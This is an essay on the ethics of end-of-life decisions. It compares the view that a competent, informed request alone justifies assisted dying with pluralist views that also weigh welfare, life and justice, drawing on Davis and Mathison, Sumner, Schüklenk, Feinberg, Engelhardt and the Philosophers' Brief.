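# Moral pluralism and autonomy in end-of-life decisions

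## What it means for autonomy to be the only or the highest value

Most people who write about the ethics of dying agree that a patient's own choice matters a great deal, but they disagree about what else matters and how much. Autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own values. Value pluralism (or moral pluralism) is the view that there are several basic moral values, none reducible to another or to a common one. At the end of life, a pluralist may hold that a patient's autonomy matters alongside other things that count in their own right, such as the patient's welfare, the value of life and justice. Some people think that a free and informed choice to die settles whether others may help. Some recognize other values but rank autonomy above them all, and some weigh autonomy against them case by case.

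People who treat autonomy as the only value and people who treat it as the highest would ask different questions about a patient described in *The Case for an Autonomy-Centered View of Physician-Assisted Death* (Davis and Mathison, 2020). Assessors in Canada approved the 94-year-old man for assisted dying, which is help to die at a competent person's own request. He cited only the frailty of old age and a wish to die alongside his wife of nearly 73 years, partly because he did not want to suffer her absence.

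On the autonomy-only view, assisted dying is morally permissible if and only if the patient autonomously requests it. Someone who holds this view would ask whether the man understood his prospects and the alternatives, whether the wish fitted his values, and whether his wife or anyone else had pressed him. If his request was autonomous, how bad his life had become would make no further difference. On the joint view, assisted dying is permissible only if the request is autonomous and death would also serve the patient's welfare. The philosopher L. W. Sumner, who defends the joint view, requires that the patient's suffering be intolerable, that it come from a medical condition, and that the patient find no other treatment acceptable. So Sumner would need to know whether frailty counts as a medical condition and how much of the man's suffering came from it.

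A person who weighs many values would want to know all of this and more, such as how the death would affect the couple's family and how approving it might affect other frail old people. Someone who gives autonomy lexical priority, meaning that other values count only when autonomy doesn't settle the question, would consider those facts only if the man's own will left the matter open.

In many real cases, the autonomy-only view and the joint view lead to the same conclusion. Brittany Maynard, whom Davis and Mathison also discuss, was 29 and had terminal brain cancer. She feared losing her mental powers and suffering pain that morphine might not relieve. Defenders of either view would accept a request like hers, so the argument is often about people like the 94-year-old instead.

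### The decisions at issue

The first of four kinds of decision is a patient's refusal of treatment that would keep them alive. The standard example is a Jehovah's Witness who declines a blood transfusion, but the religion's position has changed. On September 18, 2026, its Governing Body left red cells, white cells, plasma and platelets to each member's conscience, while the refusal of whole blood stands, according to Jehovah's Witnesses' *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*. A Witness who refuses red cells now does so on her own judgment rather than under a general ban.

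American law has long protected such refusals by competent adults. Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute* (2026) recounts the case of Bernice Brooks, a Witness who had made clear she would not accept blood. A court appointed a conservator to consent for her, and doctors transfused her. In 1965 the Illinois Supreme Court reversed the authorization.

A patient may also ask doctors to stop a treatment already under way, such as mechanical ventilation. This can be seen as a refusal, because the patient refuses to let the treatment go on, or as a request, because someone else must act. Davis and Mathison, in *Refusals and Requests* (2024), prefer to call it a request for the second reason, and add that consent makes permissible what would otherwise be a wrong. The label matters most to people who think that refusals and requests differ greatly in moral standing.

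Assisted dying includes cases where the patient takes the final step, as Oregon's law requires, and cases where a clinician does, as Dutch and Canadian law allow.

The remaining decisions concern patients who lack capacity, including people who are unconscious, people with severe dementia, and infants. Others must decide for them, sometimes using an advance directive, the patient's earlier statement about future care. Non-voluntary euthanasia ends such a patient's life, for the patient's benefit, when the patient can neither request nor refuse it. The boundary with voluntary euthanasia is not perfectly sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voluntary Euthanasia* classes a death as voluntary when an authorised proxy chooses as the patient would have chosen, even though the patient makes no request at the time. None of the positions compared here permits involuntary euthanasia, which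 ends a competent person's life against their expressed opposition.

### What makes a choice autonomous

A choice is autonomous when it is competent, informed and free of controlling pressure. The threshold for competence, or decision-making capacity, rises with the stakes, so a patient needs far more capacity to decline life-saving treatment than to decide about a bandage. An informed patient understands the relevant facts, including the risks and the alternatives. Freedom from controlling pressure is harder to define, because everyone decides under some influence. A man who asks to die because someone has threatened to kill his family does not choose autonomously, but one who asks because he cannot face life without his wife may well do so. Writers on relational autonomy stress that ties of this kind are part of who a person is, though the same ties can also become a means of coercion.

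Medicine protects even some refusals that are not autonomous in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a competent patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a simple factual mistake that there is no time to correct. His choice is not autonomous, because he is uninformed, but doctors still may not operate on him by force. Davis and Mathison agree, and hold that a valid refusal requires capacity and voluntariness but not an understanding of the details. Part of what people defend as autonomy may therefore be a right over one's own body, which a person keeps even when uninformed.

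Respecting a choice also differs from promoting a person's ability to choose. A doctor respects a choice when he accepts a patient's refusal of treatment, and promotes the ability to choose when he treats a patient's confusion so that she can decide tomorrow. Wittrock (2025), in *A human right to assisted dying?*, divides autonomy into liberty, opportunity, capacity and authenticity. A patient whom nobody hinders has liberty, for example, but she has little opportunity if there is no palliative care where she lives. Wittrock argues that gains in one of the four can reduce another.

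The philosopher J. David Velleman argued that closing off the option of voluntary euthanasia might increase patients' autonomy, because it would free them from family pressure to take it. Delgado and Parra Jounou (2026) worry instead that assisted dying laws with heavy safeguards can fall into a "trap of protection" and fail to respect the decisions of the people they protect.

Valuing autonomy can mean preserving people's ability to choose for as long as possible, or respecting what they decide while they have it. The difference is especially sharp in assisted dying because death ends that ability. On the first view, autonomy would often count against assisted dying, and on the second it counts in favour.

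### How autonomy gained its standing

For most of its history, Western medicine gave patients little say in their treatment. One ancient Hippocratic text told physicians to "conceal most things from the patient". This attitude is usually called paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing people's choices for their own good. American courts began to challenge it in the twentieth century. *Informed Consent*, an encyclopedia article, dates their recognition that patients must consent to treatment to *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* in 1914. After the Nazi experiments on prisoners, the Nuremberg Code demanded the voluntary consent of every research subject. Courts first used the phrase "informed consent" only in 1957, in the California case of Salgo, according to *Evolution of informed consent in research*.

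The obvious reason for requiring consent was to protect patients from careless or overconfident doctors. But protection cannot explain why a doctor should honour a refusal that everyone else, perhaps even the patient's family, thinks medically harmful. In the 1970s autonomy became the leading justification for consent, largely through the work of Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp, James Childress and a US national commission. Beauchamp and Childress made respect for autonomy one of four principles and did not rank it first. Donaldson (2026) observes in *The Euthyphro Dilemma, Assisted Dying, and a Virtue Ethics Approach to Autonomy* that many readers ranked it first anyway.

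Autonomy became important mainly as a defence against doctors who would impose treatment. Donaldson doubts that a request for help to die has the same authority as a refusal of treatment, because granting the request requires someone else to act. A person can share this doubt and still accept everything the reformers achieved. Davis and Mathison reply that if autonomy outweighs well-being when a patient refuses treatment, it should also do so when a patient asks for help to die.

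### One basic value or several

Value monism is the view that there is one basic moral value and that everything else matters only through it. Hedonism, on which pleasure is that value, is the textbook example. In *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism*, Tucker imagines asking a hedonist to list every good thing and explain each entry. The hedonist would explain each one by saying that it is an episode of pleasure or, as perhaps with a whole life, that it contains such episodes. A pluralist would need at least two explanations, neither of which rests on the other. Some pluralists add that the values are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common measure, but pluralism does not require this. It also does not imply relativism, the idea that every moral outlook is equally correct.

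People can easily mistake several ingredients of one value for several basic values. Conversely, the single word "well-being" may name a group of things, such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) warns that a theory which makes well-being the only value may be monist in name only.

Autonomy raises the same difficulty, because several philosophers, including Sumner, count it as part of what makes a life go well. One doctor might believe that only her patients' welfare matters, and that directing one's own life is part of welfare, along with comfort and company. Another might believe that welfare and autonomy each matter in their own right. The two will agree about most patients, but they may disagree when someone knowingly chooses what is worse for herself, such as the mother in one of Davis and Mathison's examples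 who would rather her daughter have her heart. The first doctor counts the mother's self-direction as part of her welfare, so other losses can outweigh it. The second can say that others have a reason to respect the choice even if it makes the mother's own life go worse.

People's conduct at the bedside is a poor guide to which moral theory they hold. Someone who thinks welfare is the only value may still tell doctors to honour every competent patient's refusal, because they believe patients usually know best what is good for them. Philosophers distinguish between a decision procedure, which is the rule people follow, and a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right.

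### Five claims about autonomy

The slogan that autonomy comes first can stand for at least five claims:

- Monism about autonomy: autonomy is the only basic moral value.
- Sufficiency: in one kind of case, such as assisted dying, an autonomous request is enough to make the act permissible.
- Lexical priority: whenever autonomy and another value conflict, autonomy decides, however much of the other value is at stake.
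- Greater weight: autonomy usually counts for more than other values, but enough of another value can outweigh it.
- Necessity: without an autonomous request the act is wrong, but the request alone does not make it right.

The weakest claim is that the patient's autonomous choice is necessary. Defenders of the joint view accept this claim for assisted dying and add the welfare condition, which requires that the patient's life has become bad enough for death to be a benefit. The claim would be absurd as a rule for all of medicine, since doctors could then never treat an unconscious patient.

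Giving autonomy greater weight than other values allows exceptions that giving it lexical priority does not. If a patient autonomously demands the next available donor organ ahead of others on the waiting list, hardly anyone thinks the patient must get it. Someone who gives autonomy greater weight can say that fairness outweighs the demand. Someone who gives it lexical priority can reject the demand only by denying that autonomy and fairness conflict here, perhaps by arguing that autonomy never included a claim to other people's organs.

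Lexical priority can also hold between just two values. Davis and Mathison write that autonomy "trumps" well-being when both are present, and that well-being guides the doctor when a patient cannot choose, as when an unconscious person needs blood. But they let scarcity, harm to others and a physician's conscience count against granting a request. So they rank autonomy above the patient's own good, but not above everything. William Galston, a political philosopher whom Tucker quotes, does not count a theory as pluralist if it puts all goods in one complete order. On the more usual definition, a strict ranking is still pluralist because the lower values remain basic even when higher ones override them.

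The two claims people most often confuse are monism, which holds that autonomy is the only value, and sufficiency, which holds that an autonomous choice can be enough to make an act permissible. Sufficiency does not entail monism. If two adults agree to a boxing match, their agreement may be enough to make the punches permissible, but nobody concludes that agreement is the only thing of value. Similarly, a person can think that life, welfare and justice all matter in themselves, and also that none of them makes it wrong for a willing clinician to help a competent patient who asks to die. Davis and Mathison do not extend their view to every healthcare decision. They think most people would judge that a doctor may not prescribe a dangerous and addictive opioid, even if a patient autonomously asks for it. They argue only that it is permissible for a doctor to help a patient die, not that patients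 have a right to that help.

Monism about autonomy, the view that autonomy is the only basic value, does not entail that an autonomous choice is sufficient to justify assisted dying either. Someone who holds this view and wants as much autonomy in the world as possible might oppose assisted dying because death ends a person's ability to choose, or because making it available exposes other patients to pressure.

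An argument against monism can therefore succeed without refuting the autonomy-only view. Monism about autonomy is hard to believe because the pain of an infant, or of a person who will never again make a decision, plainly matters, and not because of any choice. But the autonomy-only view concerns competent people who ask for help to die, so it implies nothing about such cases. To refute it, a critic must give an example of an autonomous request that it would be wrong to grant, or a reason why the patient's welfare must also count.

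The opioid case poses some difficulty for this view. If the doctor should refuse because the drug would be bad for the patient, then welfare can override an autonomous request, and defenders have to explain why it cannot override a request for death. In 2020 Davis and Mathison left open whether welfare was the reason to refuse. In 2024, writing about people who want opioids for pleasure, they gave other grounds for refusing such requests, including doubt that the request is autonomous and the risk of harm to others.

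## The case that a free and informed request is enough

Philosophers used to bring up the autonomy-only view mainly to argue against assisted dying. Daniel Callahan, for instance, wrote that anyone who really believes in self-determination should let a doctor kill any competent person "for any reason that suits him". He expected readers to find this absurd, but Davis and Mathison accept most of it. Although they don't claim that patients have a right to help in dying, they think a competent patient's reasons for wanting to die are up to her. Their main argument is that the joint view's welfare condition either requires nothing extra or excludes people for no good reason.

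### Whether the welfare condition adds anything

Davis and Mathison start from Sumner's requirement that the patient's suffering be intolerable. Sumner lets the patient decide what she can tolerate, and he does not limit suffering to pain. She may suffer because she has lost her dignity or independence, or because she can no longer do what made her life worth living. Davis and Mathison argue that all these kinds of suffering matter morally because the patient finds it intolerable to go on with such a life. A person may feel the same way because she can no longer live by her values, even if she has no pain. They say that anyone who autonomously asks to die has already judged that her life is no longer worth living for her. Every patient who makes an autonomous request will therefore count as suffering intolerably, so the suffering requirement adds nothing to the autonomy requirement.

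Sumner can resist this by insisting that the suffering come from a diagnosable medical condition, which rules out people who are simply tired of life. Davis and Mathison doubt that any definition of "medical condition" can justify this restriction. If it means whatever doctors currently recognize, it leaves out conditions not yet discovered, and it's unclear why a professional list should matter so much morally. If it means an illness or disability, someone must explain why life fatigue is not an illness, since it can be as severe as many that doctors recognize. Saying that doctors ought not to treat it would assume the point in dispute. Doctors also treat many people who are not ill, for example with cosmetic surgery.

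One could instead define a medical condition as, roughly, any condition that a patient asks a doctor to help with and that the doctor's skills can relieve. But by that definition, everyone who asks a doctor for help to die has a medical condition, so requiring one would exclude nobody.

Sumner also requires that the patient find no other treatment acceptable. Davis and Mathison reply that an informed choice requires knowing the alternatives, so a patient who autonomously rejects them all has met this requirement too. Dutch practice has moved partly in this direction. *Developments in euthanasia practice in the Netherlands* describes a code of practice under which an alternative may not count as reasonable if the patient rejects it, even when it might well have helped her.

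Oregon's law requires a terminal illness, with death expected within six months, and does not mention suffering. Defenders of this rule say that doctors can judge a prognosis more objectively than suffering, and that mistakes are more likely when a person might still have recovered a meaningful life. Davis and Mathison object that the rule excludes people who will suffer for years and admits dying people who are not suffering. This is a good objection to using the six-month limit to measure who is badly off, but it does less to answer the worry about mistakes. They also accept that the law might need to be stricter than ethics alone would require if a looser rule had bad enough consequences.

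The step most open to doubt is the one from suffering to the broader judgment that life is no longer worth living. Davis and Mathison give the example of a soldier who sacrifices himself to save his unit. He values their lives above his own, but he need not be suffering and his life may be going very well. They say that a person can be well off and still judge that something else she values outweighs staying alive. In 2024 they added that when a Jehovah's Witness dies after refusing blood, her death is a great loss to her, even though she values some things more than avoiding it.

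If people can autonomously choose what is worse for themselves, an autonomous request doesn't guarantee that death would benefit the person who makes it. A defender of the joint view can therefore restate the welfare condition to require that the patient judge that her life has become bad for her. The judgment would still be hers, but an autonomous request would no longer be enough to meet the condition, because the soldier would fail it.

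A patient's welfare can still matter when others rely on her word. A dentist who asks whether the anaesthetic is working relies on the patient's answer, but does so to spare her pain. In *A Right of Self-Termination?*, Velleman holds that a person is the best, though not an infallible, judge of whether his life is worth living, and that respect for his autonomy may be a further reason to defer to him. If others defer only because he is probably right, his judgment is evidence about his welfare, and strong contrary evidence could outweigh it. The autonomy-only view therefore needs respect for autonomy to be a decisive reason by itself.

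Patients also have no special authority over whether their suffering is likely to pass, because that is not a strictly subjective matter. Bioethics Today's *Concerning the Basic Idea that the Wish to End Suffering*, whose author gave birth without anaesthesia, points out that people can bear a great deal if they know it will soon be over. Davis and Mathison can answer that an informed patient knows her prognosis. But a patient could know that she would probably recover and still want to die. Her request would be informed, even though her suffering would probably not last. Sumner can't give this difference much weight, because he lets the patient reject any treatment she finds unacceptable, but someone with a stricter welfare condition can.

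Opponents of assisted dying have used a similar argument for the opposite purpose. *The Dialectic of Autonomy and Beneficence in the Standard Argument* argues that combining autonomy with beneficence, the duty to do good, cannot justify euthanasia for ill people who request it while ruling out both involuntary euthanasia and help for healthy people who ask to die. Its author concludes that the standard argument for euthanasia is unsound. Davis and Mathison would keep the permission for ill people and extend it to people who are not ill. A reader who thinks the joint view is unstable therefore still has to decide whether to reject the permission or extend it, and that depends largely on what she thinks about helping healthy people who ask to die.

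### Judging another person's suffering

A doctor who applies the welfare condition has to decide whether someone else's suffering is bad enough. Holzman (2021) observes in *The Final Act* that nobody can know how much another person suffers. She cites research suggesting that Dutch doctors therefore rely much more on the physical side of a disease and on whether it is curable than on empathy. As a result, general practitioners grant requests much less often when an illness has no physical signs. If two patients suffer equally but only one has something that shows up on a scan, that patient has the better chance of approval. This should trouble defenders of the joint view, because by their own standard the two patients have an equal claim.

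By 2024 Holzman had come to reject the suffering requirement altogether. As Donaldson summarizes her later paper, she argues that no doctor can judge another person's suffering objectively, and that linking the suffering to a medical condition doesn't help because social forces influence what counts as one. She worries that doctors will refuse people who ought to receive help. She would give the task to a new profession of end-of-life coordinators, who would not be doctors and would consider only autonomy.

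A requirement can be correct even if it is hard to apply. Courts have to decide what a defendant intended, and nobody proposes that they ignore intention because they cannot observe it. Autonomy is also hard to verify, since no one can look into a patient's mind to see whether her wish is really her own.

Holzman raised a version of this problem herself in 2021, when she examined a bill that the Dutch politician Pia Dijkstra proposed in 2016. The bill would have let coordinators help people over 75 die if they considered their lives complete. Holzman doubted that anyone could do the job well. A coordinator would have no diagnosis or prognosis, would have to decide from conversation whether a wish to die was authentic and likely to last, and might come to doubt past decisions. Removing the suffering requirement would spare coordinators one hard judgment, but they would still have to judge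 whether the wish was authentic and lasting.

Davis and Mathison are more confident. They point out that doctors already assess competence for decisions outside medicine, such as control over money, and already check for coercion. If doctors are the wrong people to assess requests to die, judges could do it instead.

In worrying about wrongful refusals, Holzman also assumes part of what is in dispute. Approving an autonomous request from someone who isn't suffering is not a mistake if autonomy is all that matters, so the suffering requirement can only cause errors. But if welfare matters too, the same approval is a grave and irreversible mistake, and the requirement prevents some of these mistakes while also causing wrongful refusals.

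Donaldson answers Holzman's complaint that the suffering requirement gives the doctor the deciding power by comparing assisted dying to a marriage, which needs both people's agreement, so that neither decides alone. The comparison defends a doctor's freedom to decline well, and Davis and Mathison's argument leaves that freedom intact. It defends the suffering requirement less well, because a bride may agree for reasons of her own, while a Dutch doctor may agree only if convinced that the patient's suffering is unbearable.

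### Arguments in favour of the view

The argument so far has been mostly against the joint view. Davis and Mathison also give several reasons to prefer their own view, besides the argument that autonomy is already enough when a patient refuses treatment.

Supporters of the autonomy-only view think one advantage is that doctors and lawmakers would no longer have to judge which lives are worth living. Under the joint view, someone must decide which illnesses or disabilities are bad enough to justify help. Braun develops this concern, with disability in mind, in *An autonomy-based approach to assisted suicide*. Under the autonomy-only view, a doctor would need to decide only whether the patient is able to choose and is choosing freely. The argument is strongest against laws that rely on a list of qualifying conditions. It has less force against Sumner, who lets patients say what they can tolerate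 but still excludes people whose suffering has no medical cause.

Another advantage of the view is that it leaves room for reasons that concern other people. Some patients want to die mainly to spare their families the strain of caring for them, and the philosopher John Hardwig has argued that there can be a duty to die. Davis and Mathison don't endorse such a duty, but they say that, so far as the idea is plausible, their view accommodates it better than one based on the patient's own suffering. They also accept that a woman could qualify because she would rather support her family than spend the money on her own medical care. Critics could cite the same example against them, since a patient whose own life is still good could die to preserve someone else's savings. Davis and Mathison insist that the decision be the patient's own and free of undue pressure, but they leave open what to say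 when the pressure comes from unjust poverty.

Davis and Mathison also compare assisted dying with abortion. People who defend abortion usually appeal to a woman's right to decide what happens to her body, as Judith Jarvis Thomson did in 1971. These defenders don't ask a doctor to certify that the abortion would be good for her. Doctors likewise perform vasectomies because patients want them. Davis and Mathison conclude that medicine already treats some requests as sufficient, so their view doesn't make assisted dying an exception.

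This comparison will persuade only people who already accept abortion on request, and even they may see a difference. A woman who cannot get an abortion has to go through a pregnancy and birth she doesn't want, which is an obvious reason to presume that she is the best judge of her own interests. A healthy person who asks to die would lose everything that the rest of life might bring. Someone who thinks welfare matters could therefore want a welfare test for assisted dying but not for abortion, where it would hardly ever change the answer. The comparison does show that people who reject the autonomy-only view need to explain what makes assisted dying different. If they support abortion and vasectomy on request, they cannot answer that doctors should act only for the patient's medical good.

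Davis and Mathison's other example is body integrity identity disorder, in which a person experiences a limb as foreign and wants a surgeon to remove it. They would allow the amputation if other treatments had failed or the patient had rejected them. But they note that one can also defend it as relief from the extreme suffering the limb causes. The example therefore does little to show that autonomy is enough without welfare.

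### Three hard cases

Jerome Bickenbach imagined doctors patrolling school grounds in search of despondent but competent seventeen-year-olds who have failed geography or cannot find a date for the prom. If a competent request is enough, it seems permissible for these doctors to help them die. Davis and Mathison reply that the example depends on details that suggest the teenagers lack autonomy. A despondent, naive teenager is probably not competent enough to make this decision, and doesn't grasp that his troubles are overwhelmingly likely to pass. Davis and Mathison accept that a doctor may help a teenager die if he is clearly competent and his wish is stable and well informed.

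The reply is partly convincing, because someone whose wish has lasted for years and who has thought hard about the alternatives is unlike the boy Bickenbach described. But a harder case is a boy who understands that he will probably be happy again within a year and gives that fact no weight. He isn't missing any information, yet many people would say that he is making a terrible mistake about his own good, and that this is why a doctor must refuse. Davis and Mathison could say that such indifference to his own future shows that he isn't autonomous, but that looks like a judgment about his welfare rather than his autonomy. If they don't say this, they must accept that a doctor may help him die.

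The next case is a healthy person who wants to die so that others can have his organs. He doesn't qualify under the joint view because he isn't suffering. Davis and Mathison admit that many doctors would doubt that such a strange request was autonomous, and would decline it. But if the request was autonomous, they say, he has judged that his death is worth more than his continued life, and nothing else is needed to justify granting it.

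This case separates the two views more clearly than the case of the seventeen-year-old, because the donor may be a mature and thoughtful man whose life is good. Admiration for his reasons does not support the claim that reasons are irrelevant, though it will lead some readers to conclude that a welfare condition is too strict. Donaldson, who rejects the autonomy-only view, says that saving another person is perhaps the most obvious good reason to choose death. A better test of the autonomy-only view replaces the generous motive with a bad one, such as a healthy man's wish to make his brother feel guilty. If that man is equally competent, informed and free from pressure, his request has the same standing on that view as the donor's. Davis and Mathison could still doubt that he was autonomous, or say that a doctor had good grounds to decline, but they could not say that his motive made it wrong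 for a willing doctor to help.

In the last case, a patient autonomously asks for a dangerous opioid, and Davis and Mathison do not insist that autonomy is sufficient. They deny that this is inconsistent, because anyone who thinks autonomy must be sufficient for every medical request or for none must either reject abortion on request or allow the opioids. They suggest that assisted dying and abortion are alike in that both involve significant decisions about how our lives go. They admit that they haven't worked out how far the principle extends.

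If defenders concede that autonomy is sufficient only for some requests, they need to explain which ones. The significance of the decision is a doubtful criterion on its own, because a decision about drugs can also shape the rest of a person's life. And if the reason to refuse a request for a drug is that it would harm the patient, that reason usually applies more strongly to a healthy patient's request to die, since death would usually be the greater harm.

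The other grounds for refusal that Davis and Mathison gave in 2024 avoid the problem in most real cases. But a patient could be clearly autonomous and endanger nobody else by using the drug. Davis and Mathison hold that a doctor should not refuse a request merely because the doctor thinks the treatment would be too harmful, so they seem committed to allowing the prescription in this case unless they can find another ground for refusal. Some people will accept that result. It would make their position more uniform, but they would have to give up the common judgment they began with in 2020.

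Those who would grant a request for assisted dying but refuse one for an addictive drug might appeal to the patient's future autonomy, since addiction can take away a person's control over his own life. But death takes away that control completely, so they would have to say that living under a compulsion is worse for autonomy than not living at all. This is not absurd, since an addict goes on making choices that are not fully his own, while a dead person makes none. But the argument compares outcomes for the patient and no longer simply defers to his request.

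### Whether welfare returns through the test of capacity

Critics may suspect that Davis and Mathison have only moved the welfare condition into the assessment of autonomy. A doctor who assesses a request to die will look at the patient's age, illness and prospects, which are the same facts that the joint view uses, and will more readily believe that the request is autonomous if the patient is dying.

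Davis and Mathison agree that doctors will often reason this way, but they distinguish evidence of autonomy from autonomy itself. They imagine a patient who has no recognized illness and is nowhere near the end of her life. If their view contained a hidden welfare condition, nobody could judge her to be autonomous. On their view, a doctor might find it harder to be sure that she is autonomous, but she would qualify if the doctor became sure. The joint view would still exclude her, so the example is a good answer to the charge that the two views are the same.

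It is a less complete answer to the charge that welfare plays no part in their view. They accept that a decision requires more capacity when more is at stake. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whom they cite for this idea, held that the standard should depend partly on the expected harms and benefits to the patient. On that standard, a healthy twenty-year-old would need more capacity to choose death than a person with three painful weeks to live, because the twenty-year-old has much more to lose. Welfare would therefore affect how much capacity a person needs, though it would never block a request from someone who has enough.

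Davis and Mathison could avoid this by setting one high threshold for every request to die. A dying patient whose mind was slightly impaired would then face the same test as a healthy young person, which may seem harsh. They would still need to explain why the threshold is high. The natural explanation is that death is usually a great loss to the person who dies, though they could say instead that it is irreversible.

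### Access for anyone who persistently asks

Schüklenk (2024), in *Rethinking Assisted Dying*, rejects the idea that riskier choices require more capacity. He fears that a doctor who disapproves of a request will call it unreasonable and then declare the patient incompetent, especially if she has no terminal illness or pain. He prefers the standard of the Dutch review committees, under which the patient must be able to understand her situation and prognosis, consider alternatives and assess what her decision implies. Because this standard doesn't rise with the stakes, a doctor cannot use it to bring in welfare in the way just described. But it gives a doctor less reason to turn away someone like Bickenbach's seventeen-year-old, who may well meet it. Schüklenk sets aside the question of minors and, for adults, relies on the requirement that the wish persist.

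Schüklenk concludes that any legally competent person who persistently requests assisted dying should have access to it, including people who are not patients. He starts from John Stuart Mill's claim that people are sovereign over their own bodies. In his view, others may interfere briefly to check that a person is competent and not being coerced, but after that they should not prevent her death. He then argues that if the law lets a person do something, it should, other things being equal, let someone else help. Other things may not be equal, because a helper may have duties that the person asking does not have.

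Schüklenk also argues that an assisted death does less damage to people and their relationships than an unassisted suicide, so refusing assistance also does harm. This argument is about welfare and applies only to people who would otherwise end their lives alone. Many people who once wanted to die are later glad to be alive. Schüklenk cites a study that followed about 400 people who had survived a suicide attempt, of whom 21.6 percent said they wished it had succeeded. He takes the figure to show that a substantial minority do not change their minds, and he treats the majority's regret as a reason to require that a wish to die be stable.

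Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a similar position on eligibility in 2020, when it decriminalized assisted suicide services. According to *Critical Medical Ethics as an Approach to the Debate About Assisted Suicide*, the court held that the right to a self-determined death does not depend on age, illness or unbearable suffering. The ruling did not cover voluntary euthanasia.

Schüklenk asks more of doctors than Davis and Mathison do. He thinks doctors ought to provide assisted dying where only they are allowed to, although he suggests that a separate, tightly regulated profession might serve people who are not ill.

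In another respect, Schüklenk is more cautious than Davis and Mathison. His criteria include an intractable condition that makes life not worth living in the person's own considered judgment. The condition need not be medical, and he counts misery that neither the person nor those around her can change. This modest welfare requirement would exclude the healthy organ donor, whom Davis and Mathison accept. But Schüklenk leaves it out of his conclusion, where he asks only that the person be competent and the request considered, voluntary and stable.

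The difference matters because a stable wish to die can show both that the wish is the person's own and that the unhappiness will not pass. Holzman compares a person of sixty who has wanted to die for thirty years with a woman of seventy-six who has wanted to die for eight months, since her husband's death. The longer history is better evidence on both points. A defender of the autonomy-only view can accept waiting to establish the first. If the widow still asked to die years later, but new company would probably make her happy again, she could have help under Schüklenk's shorter list but might not under his longer one.

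## The case that autonomy outranks every other value

Several philosophers and one constitutional court accept that welfare, life and justice matter, but rank a person's own choice above some or all of them. These claims are broader than the view that an autonomous request is enough for assisted dying, which someone can hold without saying how autonomy compares with other values in the rest of life. The reasons given for the broader claims differ, and some support a stronger ranking than others.

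### Sovereignty over one's own life

In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1983) compared a person to an independent country. A foreign fishing boat in a country's waters is less serious than foreign jets over its capital, but both violate its sovereignty. Being small and convenient does not excuse the boat's intrusion. Feinberg thought people have the same kind of authority over their bodies and the critical decisions of their lives. If a man wants to be sterilized and a surgeon is willing, the state infringes his autonomy by forbidding the operation as wicked or unwise.

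This authority can conflict with what is good for the person who has it. Feinberg saw four ways of dealing with the conflict. The first is to say that people have a right to decide only so far as deciding is good for them. The second is to say that interference always does a person more harm than good, so the conflict never arises, but Feinberg thought nobody could show this. The third is to treat the right to decide and the person's good as equally basic and balance them. The fourth, which Feinberg preferred, is to treat the right as basic and put it first whenever the two conflict.

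To defend this choice, Feinberg asked readers to imagine being the person whose decision others want to overrule. That person will be glad to have a factual mistake corrected, but not to have the others' values replace his own when they disagree about which risks are worth taking. He may also be knowingly giving up his own good for other people or for a cause, and Feinberg doubted that any reader in that position would want to be stopped.

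In the exercise, readers take the person's side at the moment of choosing. A man who was stopped and has since recovered might judge the interference differently. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, points out that on Feinberg's view the present self has authority over later selves, so later gratitude does nothing to justify the interference.

Feinberg's view also answers the argument that autonomy counts against assisted dying because death ends a person's ability to choose. He distinguished the right to govern oneself from the number of options a person has. Options are one good among others, and a person may trade them away. He wrote that if the Canadian parliament voted to join the United States and other countries used threats to prevent it, they would violate Canada's sovereignty while preserving its independence. He concluded that an adult may give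 away everything he owns or end his own life, and that the choice is his even if others find it unreasonable.

As Arneson explains, Feinberg let the state protect people from choices that are not voluntary enough, and he required more voluntariness when the possible harm was greater or harder to reverse. A request to die would therefore have to meet a very high standard of voluntariness. If it did, the patient's own welfare could no longer count against it.

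### Permission between moral strangers

Feinberg admitted that he could not prove that people have this authority. H. Tristram Engelhardt Jr., an American physician and philosopher, looked for an argument that did not depend on an unproven conviction. In *The Foundations of Bioethics* (1986), he started from the fact that people in a modern society are often "moral strangers", who share neither a ranking of values nor an authority to settle their disputes.

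Suppose a patient wants help to die, his doctor is willing, and a neighbour thinks the act is gravely wrong. Someone trying to show by reason alone that the neighbour is right would have to rank life above relief from suffering, and any argument for that ranking would rest on values the patient doesn't share. Engelhardt thought that philosophers since the Enlightenment had tried and failed to escape this problem. If he was right, people who want to settle their disputes without force can rely only on agreement. The patient and the doctor have given each other permission, and the neighbour has no authority over them that they have reason to recognize. Wear calls the result a "bare-bones sort of ethics" in *The foundations of secular bioethics*, and asks whether secular morality has to be so thin.

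On this argument, permission comes first even if it isn't the most valuable thing in life. Engelhardt was an Orthodox Christian who believed that assisted suicide was seriously wrong. But he denied that he could show this to people outside his faith, or that a secular state had the authority to impose that view on them.

The argument depends on more agreement than it appears to. Before anyone can rely on a patient's permission, someone must decide whether the patient has the capacity to give it. People who disagree about values also disagree about how much understanding and stability this requires, and about who may speak for a patient who has lost capacity. The neighbour could add that a rule allowing whatever the parties agree to is itself a moral position, which he rejects. Engelhardt can reply that the only alternative is force. But a democracy forces people to do many things that some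 of them never agreed to, such as paying for other people's medical care. Those who think this legitimate must believe in some source of common authority besides individual permission, and they can ask why that authority should not extend to assisted dying.

### What a state may not impose

Six philosophers made a narrower argument to the US Supreme Court when it was considering bans on assisted suicide in Washington and New York. They were Ronald Dworkin, Thomas Nagel, Robert Nozick, John Rawls, Thomas Scanlon and Judith Jarvis Thomson, who disagreed about much else. *The Philosopher's Brief* (Dworkin, Nagel and colleagues, 1996) argued that decisions about faith, marriage, children and death reflect people's convictions about why life has value, and that a free society must leave such decisions to the individual. Some people fight death with every available treatment, while others think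 that living on in the only way they can would disfigure the life they have made. The philosophers argued that a government that forbids all help to dying patients who hold the second view must be relying on its own view of life's value, which the Constitution does not let it impose.

The government's lawyers answered that no system of rules could reliably prevent mistaken deaths. Dworkin and colleagues replied that the same mistakes can happen when patients ask doctors to withdraw life support, which states regulate but do not forbid. They added that a ban guarantees mistakes of the opposite kind, because it forces competent people to go on with lives they find unbearable. They accepted that states could demand proof that a request was informed, stable and free, and could even err on the side of caution. They claimed only a right to the help of a willing doctor.

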